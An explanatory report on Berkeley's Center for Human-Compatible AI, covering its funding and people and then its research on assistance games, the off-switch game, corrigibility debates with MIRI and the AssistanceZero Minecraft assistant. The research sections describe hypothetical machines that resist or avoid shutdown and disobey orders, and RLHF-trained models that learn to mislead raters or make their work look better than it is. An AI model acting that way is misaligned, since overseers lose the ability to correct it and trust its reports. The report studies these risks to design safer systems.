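# The leadership of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI since 2016

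## The 2016 founding grant and the people who have run the center since

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell University and the University of Michigan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in August 2016 and still directs it. Its researchers work on what Russell calls the problem of control, which is how people can keep power over machines that make decisions at least as well as people do. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, gave the aim as reorienting AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, explained that someone must be able to prove that a system will work, in unexpected situations as well as expected ones, and that seeming to work is not enough.

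### The problem

Much of the center's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a machine by trial and error. At each step the machine is in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a number *R(s, a)*. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Training pushes the machine toward whatever way of acting makes the expected total largest, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

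*R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …*

In chess, the scoring rule can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The machine learns openings and endgames because they raise its total score. It has no other information about what its makers want.

This works as long as the rule captures everything that matters. Russell calls the usual practice the standard model. People fix an objective in advance, assume that it is complete and correct, and build a machine that pursues it. He discussed the idea again in an October 2026 interview, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported at length in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He said the standard model did well in the laboratory. A robot that can only roll around a building has few options, and people can foresee most of what it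 might do. Trouble comes when a machine acts in the wider world, where it has far more options than its makers thought about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and had his wish granted literally.

In the 2022 report, Russell pointed to social media companies, whose systems already help choose what half the world's population sees each day. The companies set these systems to maximize "engagement". Russell blamed that objective for a drift toward extremes but gave no data in the report to support this causal claim.

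Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a notice for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the new center's main line of research as value alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what people want instead of a faulty written description of it. The method at the top of the center's list of possible topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the researcher supplies the reward function and the machine looks for behavior.

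Unfortunately, many reward functions will explain the same behavior. A driver who brakes at a crossing may care about pedestrians or about fines. A reward function that gives zero to everything explains any behavior, since no action is better than another. So the researcher has to add assumptions about people, especially about how reliably they act on their wishes. If a chess player blunders away her queen, a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose it.

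Open Philanthropy, the center's first funder, also listed this difficulty as a possible topic, calling it "the implications of computational limitations and human inconsistency". Another topic was how to handle values that depend on concepts such as "health" and "death", which nobody has fully defined and a machine can only partly observe. Others were more philosophical, such as how to trade one person's interests against another's and whether values stay stable over the long term.

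In the October 2026 interview, as InternetUA reported, Russell said he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, because people take it to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want. He considers such a machine unattainable. The center instead proposes a machine that stays unsure what people want and keeps learning it from their behavior. Its researchers formalize this as an assistance game.

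### The founding grant

On August 29, 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving recommends grants, and the foundation Good Ventures pays them.

Most of Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant concern the growth of AI safety as a field. It expected an academic center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and to allow people already in the field to spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish the field's place within machine learning. Its staff were studying how philanthropists build new fields, and they had the impression that successful efforts very commonly include new academic centers.

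The other reason for the grant was Russell himself. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. Open Philanthropy thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of comparable seniority it knew of, and that he was an effective communicator with a good reputation among his colleagues. This account is the funder's own explanation, and Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication, so it is good evidence of why Open Philanthropy made the grant but weaker evidence of how other computer scientists saw him.

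Russell estimated that the center, if fully funded, could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averages $1.11 million a year, which is below even the low end of the first figure. He had some other money:

- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute
- about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder
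- about $1.5 million, spread over ten years, from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity

Most of this already had a use or soon would. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for a grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. The application probably failed, since in 2022 Russell named gifts from organizations and individuals as the center's primary support. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give a substantial sum soon, and understood that Russell would not announce a center without one. This grant therefore seems to have decided whether CHAI would exist in 2016.

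Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast as an experiment in checking its own judgment. It gave a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think the center had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant page doesn't give the outcome. The spending condition looked harder to meet, since CHAI would have had to find almost $900,000 a year elsewhere or use up the grant early. Open Philanthropy gave the center more than twice as much money in 2021, which suggests that its advisors were at least not disappointed with the center's reputation.

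### Where the money has come from since

Before that renewal, Open Philanthropy had added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the January 2021 renewal as $11,955,246 over five years, to expand research and student training. Together with the 2016 founding grant, the two grants total $17,710,796. At $2.39 million a year, the renewal was only about a third of the annual budget Russell once had in mind.

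The center also received money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, because professors and students had given it the impression that the center could get more done with more engineering help. A further $705,000 followed in November 2019, split between one year of support for machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI. The largest BERI grant, recommended in February 2022, was $1,126,160 for an in-house computing cluster and a part-time administrator to look after it. Open Philanthropy later recommended $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns, to cover stipends, software and computing. These four grants total $2,581,160, not counting an earlier one in July 2017.

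Other known donors have given much less. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022, compared with more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, about 95% of the listed money. (The $17.1 million is some $600,000 less than the total above, probably because Good Ventures changed the amount of the renewal in April 2024.) The list leaves out smaller gifts and any research grants the professors hold in their own names. Government money has played a small part. Russell described a National Science Foundation workshop in October 2022, with 51 attendees, as the center's first government-funded workshop.

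The renewal's five years ended around January 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* lists a more recent gift, $775,000 in February 2025, that went to the InterACT Lab, led by the roboticist and CHAI investigator Anca Dragan, rather than to the center. Open Philanthropy also lists $59,400 for the same lab through BERI. The center has relied heavily on one donor, which leaves it exposed when that donor's grant runs out. It is more exposed if the donor now prefers to fund individual groups, though one gift is too little to establish that preference.

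### The director and the executive director

Russell studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined Berkeley, where he has chaired his department. He is CHAI's faculty director, supervises many of its doctoral students and postdocs, and is by a wide margin its most visible member. The 2022 report recorded 29 invited talks in eighteen months, and the 2023 report referred to "hundreds" of talks and media appearances in a year. *Stuart Russell*, a profile from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists a second directorship, at Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. He became that center's first director when it opened in 2022 and now shares the job with Jodi Halpern, according to the Kavli Foundation's announcement, *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director*.

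Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, oversees operations and strategy and advises on policy. The Org's *Mark Nitzberg* dates his appointment to February 2017, about six months after the launch. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a contributor's profile from a Singapore government site, calls him the "founding Executive Director", which is consistent with that date.

Nitzberg came from business more than from academic research. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*, he earned a Harvard doctorate in computer vision and human perception in 1991, then built companies and products in fields from portfolio optimization to film. The last of the companies, Blindsight, made assistive technology for people with low vision. Amazon acquired it, and Nitzberg became director of computer vision products at Amazon's subsidiary A9. He is also head of strategic outreach for the Berkeley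 AI Research Lab, the larger group that includes CHAI. The FAR.AI profile *Mark Nitzberg* also lists him as interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a role he has held since October 2024.

CHAI's staff has always been small. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Rosie Campbell joined as assistant director in October 2017 and Andrew Critch joined as the first research scientist in March 2018. Critch had already helped launch CHAI and BERI while on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit. CHAI now lists Sarah Otis as assistant director and Critch as a part-time researcher who spends most of the week running a company, Encultured AI.

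### The other investigators

The grant named seven professors besides Russell as co-principal investigators and collaborators. A principal investigator is a professor formally responsible for research under a grant. Three of the seven worked at Berkeley, and their specialties matched the parts of the problem quite closely.

Pieter Abbeel brought methods for learning from demonstration. His apprenticeship learning algorithms let a machine learn a skill from an expert's example, and helicopters used them to fly aerobatics that only exceptional human pilots can manage. He later won the 2021 ACM Prize in Computing, a leading mid-career award. He was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, and he co-founded the robotics company Covariant. Amazon announced in August 2024 that it was hiring him and Covariant's other founders.

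Anca Dragan was an assistant professor in 2016, with a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon. Her lab studies robots that work around people, which have to predict what people will do and act in ways people can anticipate. FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan*, still online in mid-2026, lists her as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley.

Tom Griffiths is the psychologist of the three. He builds mathematical models of thinking and compares what people do with the best possible solution to the same problem. Inverse reinforcement learning needs such a model to avoid the mistake about the lost queen. Griffiths has since moved to Princeton, though CHAI still counts him among its faculty.

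The remaining four were Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. CHAI's faculty list no longer includes Halpern. Three names on it are new since the founding: the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and two computer scientists, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who work largely on health and inequality or public policy. The list does not reliably show where people work now, as Lombrozo's entry still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

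### Size, output and former students

In the last full count of the center, from April 2022, Russell reported nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them PhD students) and a staff of five. CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the eighteen months to the end of 2021. For the twelve months to April 2023, Russell reported 32 papers by student researchers, three new postdocs, four new affiliates and two new graduate students. The two paper counts cover different groups of researchers, so comparing them does not establish whether output rose or fell. Attendance at the annual workshop grew from over 150 online in 2021 to over 200 in person in June 2023.

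More recent pages have no comparable figures. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our Research* page describes a lab that develops theory, runs experiments, educates the public and advises on policy. The center continues to post new papers by its postdocs, students and affiliates.

Open Philanthropy hoped the founding grant would bring more people into the field, and CHAI's alumni are its clearest result. The center lists fifteen former PhD students. Three are professors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, the lead author of the center's early papers on assistance games. Five work at AI safety organizations, among them Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Five more went to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, including Rohin Shah, who works on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. Some entries may be out of date, and the list omits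 at least one graduate, Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. By this list, two-thirds of the fifteen went to AI safety organizations or to three of the largest AI developers, although nobody can say how many would have done so without CHAI.

### Investigators with company jobs

CHAI has overlapped with the AI industry since it opened in 2016, when Abbeel was at OpenAI. The center's strategy favors this overlap. Russell wrote in 2022 that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them, and that the center's approach had to become normal in mainstream AI rather than stay within a small safety community. By that standard, Dragan's position directing safety work at Google DeepMind is a success. As a CHAI investigator, she can bring the center's ideas to the people who build the models, which conference papers don't guarantee.

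CHAI also advises governments on how to regulate AI, and Google and Amazon have a large commercial interest in those rules. A company employee is usually less free than a professor to publish or to criticize the employer, and has less time for students. This doesn't mean that Dragan or Abbeel has tilted the center's research or policy advice, and CHAI's reports contain no sign of it. But a legislator who looked up the two investigators in *Our People* would find their Berkeley professorships and Abbeel's old job at OpenAI, and nothing about Google DeepMind or Amazon. This omission matters because the center gives policy advice, and adding two lines would fix it.

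## The theory of assistance games and the off-switch result

The center's best-known theory dates from the year it opened. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) described value alignment as a game in which a person and a machine are on the same team. The paper called the game CIRL, after its title, and later papers often call it an assistance game.

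"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the machine would adopt the person's reward function as its own. A robot that watches someone reach for coffee every morning should conclude that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward. The second problem is harder. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible and ignores the machine, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

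### How the game works

Formally, an assistance game is a list of everything the two players need:

*M* = ⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, γ⟩

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the person (H, for human) and the machine (R, for robot).
- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the players take actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ.
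- Θ is the set of things the person might want. Only the person sees the true one, θ.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) is the reward, which depends on θ and goes to both players.
- *P*₀(*s*₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know these probabilities, so they are also the machine's first beliefs about what the person wants.
- γ is the discount factor for later rewards.

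At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The machine has to infer θ from the person's behavior. The definition doesn't require the person to teach or the machine to learn, but both have a reason to, because they share a reward and the person gets more of what she wants if the machine knows what that is.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, each matching a part of the game. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which corresponds to the shared reward. The machine is initially uncertain about those preferences, so it has *P*₀ but not θ. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about preferences, as the person's actions are in the game.

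### Two results about the game

When two agents each know things the other doesn't, the time needed to plan for them grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier. Their proof uses a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and gives each of them a rule to follow. The person's rule covers every possible θ ("if you want soup, chop tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, slice bread"). The coordinator is a single agent, and θ is the only thing it can't see, so the problem becomes a standard one called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states. The machine can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history of the game.

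The coordinator is hypothetical. It would require the person and the machine to agree on a plan before they start, which the authors called "clearly infeasible in reality".

Their other main result is that a person can do better by teaching the robot what she values than by acting as she would alone. Suppose she wants paperclips and staples, where a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and alone she would make two of them, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from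 the robot's.

In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). If she acted as if she were alone, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. So she does better by taking the machine into account, even if it is designed to assume that she ignores it. Designers should therefore expect users to break this assumption, which underlies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

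The paper tested this on a simulated robot moving around a grid. For the first half of each run a simulated person steered, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. Some simulated people went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there. Others chose routes to inform the robot, for example by visiting both of two good areas. Across 500 random reward settings, with either 3 or 10 features of the grid to learn about, the informative routes did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001), including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. Because the people were simulated, the experiment is good evidence that informative demonstrations help, but it doesn't show whether real people give them.

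*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes another way the machine loses out if it assumes that people act as if alone. Suppose slicing bread is the only sensible first step for toast and one of two equally good first steps for a sandwich. A machine that starts at 50–50 between the two and sees the person slice bread should move to two-thirds in favor of toast, but no higher, however rational the person is. If the machine took into account that she was trying to inform it, slicing bread could settle the question, because she would have chosen the other step for a sandwich.

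### A model of teaching and a faster method

The coordinator result assumes perfectly rational people. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a model of human behavior from cognitive science. Griffiths, the psychologist among the founding investigators, was one of the ten authors, and the model of teaching came from work he had published in 2014 with Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman. In this model, a person usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and she judges an action partly by its effect on the machine's beliefs. The machine uses the same model to interpret her actions.

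One test of the model used a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, where the machine didn't know which one the person wanted. With a fairly reliable person, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, against 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic person the figures were 29% and 24%, so the method needs people who are reasonably good at choosing. It also needs a shared convention. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the obvious pairing works, but so does the reverse if the person and the machine both expect it, and the theory doesn't determine which they will settle on.

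These games were also slow to solve. The imaginary coordinator has to consider every rule the person might follow, and the number of rules is |*A*ᴴ| to the power |Θ|. With three actions and six recipes, there are 729. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that an algorithm can ignore nearly all of these rules. The person knows θ, so for any plan the machine might follow, the algorithm can calculate what she would do in response. It then has to search only over the machine's own actions.

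| Number of recipes | Standard method (seconds) | Faster method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. It also works when people choose imperfectly, as long as the machine has a model of how their choices depend on the value of each option. In some solutions, a person who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn, because picking up any ingredient might have led the machine to infer the wrong goal. These were simplified kitchen problems, and a much larger test came only in 2025.

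### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to show when a machine would let a person switch it off.

The machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person. She knows *U*, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[*U*] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so that she can press the off switch if she wants to. A rational person lets the machine go ahead if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Whatever *U* turns out to be, that is at least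 as good as *U* and at least as good as 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

A machine never does worse by deferring to a rational person. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks that *U*, the value of its proposed action to that person, could be positive or negative. If the machine is certain of *U*, it gains nothing by deferring.

Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

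| Machine's choice | If *U* = +10 | If *U* = −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

This works only if the person is rational. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 0.4, that is less than the 2 the machine expects to gain by acting at once. If the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine defers only if the person's error rate is lower than its own estimate of the probability that the action is bad. A machine that was 99.9% sure would not defer to anyone who made more than one mistake in a thousand, even if its confidence was misplaced.

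Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same pattern. The machine has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when people are more reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

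"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a machine should not always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

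### Wrong assumptions inside the machine

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders from a person and can ignore any of them. It proves that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a machine that learns her preferences from her orders can serve her better by sometimes disobeying, and the eventual benefit can be larger if she makes more mistakes. The machine also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only if that order is the best one available.

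This argument for disobedience holds only if the machine's model of what the person cares about is right. In simulations, a machine whose model left out some of those things obeyed too little, and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. A machine whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. The paper therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

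They also proposed a test in which the machine obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks whether its model can account for each one separately. A good model nearly always can, so if the machine's model often fails, the model is probably missing something and the machine should keep obeying. They hoped that machines would eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but wanted them to err toward obedience until then.

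*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that no amount of learning would correct. A machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the person says, even if she orders it to shut down. One time in twenty this loses 50, an average loss of 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the person loses on average whatever she does.

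If the designers force the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the states in which the button works, it will do so, and the problem returns. Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed: a machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one may rate its predictions of the person as perfect and then choose the bad action every time.

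One reply is that the off-switch theorem assumes correct beliefs, which Carey's machine doesn't have. This is true but not very reassuring, since people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. Carey suggested a better answer, which is to give the machine a small module that shuts it down on command. The module would be simple enough for someone to verify, and the machine would have no reason to remove it. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL, but didn't construct one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, accepts that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

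### Machines that have finished learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised an objection, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, that doesn't depend on a programming error. Suppose a machine has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely possibilities, and a compromise between them would score 50 out of 100. If the machine lets people switch it off, they will reach 70, because they are less capable than the machine but know their own goal. The machine should therefore accept shutdown rather than pursue the compromise. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which possibility is correct, and then score 100. A sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this and resist shutdown from the beginning.

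In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the off switch is the machine's only source of information. They had similarly warned that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

Resistance would matter much less if the machine were guaranteed to end up with the right goal. MIRI is concerned that nobody knows how to write down starting beliefs that would reliably lead there. A machine with bad starting beliefs might learn all it could, arrive at the wrong goal and have no reason left to defer.

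Russell replied in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post containing his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He said that the objection requires a machine certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. A machine with broad starting beliefs, he argued, would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. If it ended up pursuing something slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still do far better than they could unaided.

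Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop learning once more evidence wasn't worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain, and would then act on an average of the remaining possibilities. He expected that average to be disastrous under any learning rule that anyone can currently state.

Russell's 99.9% figure depends on the assumption that a small mistake in a machine's beliefs leads to a small loss. That may not be true, since King Midas overlooked only food and his family, and his wish was still a disaster. MIRI seems to be right on the narrower question of shutdown. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction as long as correction is the best way for it to learn, but it doesn't protect people from a machine whose starting beliefs left out what those people want. Whether that problem is fatal depends on how hard it is to choose good starting beliefs, and neither side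 had proved how hard it is.

### Many people and conflicting values

The basic assistance game has one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) considered a machine that learns from several people and tries to maximize some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. The people no longer have the same goal as the machine, so they may have a reason to mislead it.

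The paper applies a theorem from voting theory that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If people care much more about what the machine does later than about their own demonstrations, a deterministic system must allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Otherwise, at least one person's best strategy will depend on what the others do. In a small simulation, a person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person had similar tastes, but a misleading demonstration worked better when their tastes were very different.

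Their proposed remedy is to have people take turns controlling the system and live with the results of each choice, so that a misleading choice has an immediate downside for the person who makes it. This reduces the number of situations in which people benefit from misleading the machine, but doesn't eliminate them. Conflict also weakens the off-switch result. If *U* is the total benefit to everyone, a person who presses the switch may be telling the machine only that the action is bad for her.

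In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that there is a true θ even for one person. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale, so no single reward function can represent them all. An assistance game assumes that a person has a reward function and allows the machine to be unsure only about which one it is.

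One reply is to keep several objectives and rule out only the options that are worse on all of them. Spizzirri answers that the machine must still choose among the rest, and that it can do so only by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person each time, which would be impractical at scale. But an assistance game encourages the machine to ask in difficult cases, and asking would be enough if such cases were rare. Berlin's view is also influential rather than settled, and it still allows many comparisons. Someone who can't rank liberty against equality can still be sure that she doesn't want a machine to poison the water supply. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for narrow tools under human supervision, and the objection is much stronger against a machine that makes public policy than against one that helps cook dinner.

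## The Minecraft assistant of 2025 and the widening of the agenda

For most of CHAI's first decade, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings. The faster method of 2018 handled six recipes, and every published game had fewer than 20 possible goals. Meanwhile, companies trained their assistants with a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) presented the first method that works on a large assistance game. They hope it will eventually replace RLHF. Cassidy Laidlaw, a Berkeley graduate student, was the lead author, and Russell and Dragan were co-authors.

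### RLHF and its faults

A company that uses RLHF first trains a model to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tunes it to imitate good answers written by people. Next, raters compare the model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like. The company uses these predictions as a reward function and trains the first model to score as high as it can.

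Laidlaw and colleagues object to RLHF partly because raters make mistakes. A model can earn a high rating for an answer that only looks good, so training may reward deception. They also object that RLHF gives a model no reason to stay unsure about what the user wants. Raters usually judge one response at a time, which favors a confident guess over a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better result two messages later.

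The first objection has good support. In a 2024 paper that CHAI summarized on its website, Russell, Dragan and others proved that when raters see only part of what a model does, RLHF can teach the model to make its work look better than it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in which language models learned to mislead people because their training rewarded good feedback. The second objection applies mainly to the usual form of RLHF, since some researchers have used feedback on whole conversations instead. Emmons and colleagues also note that RLHF can count as one way of solving an assistance game, so the two approaches are less opposed than Laidlaw and colleagues suggest.

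### Building houses with a hidden plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This makes over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one.

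The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that learns directly from the points. It barely helped, because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Its score also depended on what the person did, which made the effect of its own actions hard to detect. PPO did slightly better when the researchers counted only the assistant's own points and encouraged it to place correct blocks. They warned that counting only its own points could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

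PPO had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time. AssistanceZero separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can run these simulations because it has the rules and the score, but an assistant has no direct information about what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from the history of the game. For every position, the network gives a probability for each block type, and the search uses these probabilities to estimate the value of each action.

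If the network gives an 80% chance that an empty position should hold stone, placing stone there gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the chance is only 40%, placing stone loses 0.2 points on average, and the assistant does better to wait and see what the person builds next. The assistant is therefore cautious when it is uncertain, without a separate rule for caution.

The first test used a simulated person and houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

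| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with changed rewards | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off search during the test. Its advantage therefore came from what it learned in training, not from extra computing during the game.

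### The simulated person

An assistant trained this way needs a human model, a simulated person to practice with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games and compared several ways of simulating them. Models designed only to score points were far too good, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best had finished only 71% after 20 minutes, while real people had finished 95%. The closest match combined imitation with search, reaching 26% after three minutes and 91% after 20.

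Assistants that had practiced with the point-scoring models did worst when the researchers paired them with other simulated people. Like much of the center's early theory, those models assumed a rational person.

With the closest-matching model, a simulated person needed 245 actions alone and 179 with help from AssistanceZero. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four.

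### The study with real people

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant they had. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would work out the right height and remove the others.

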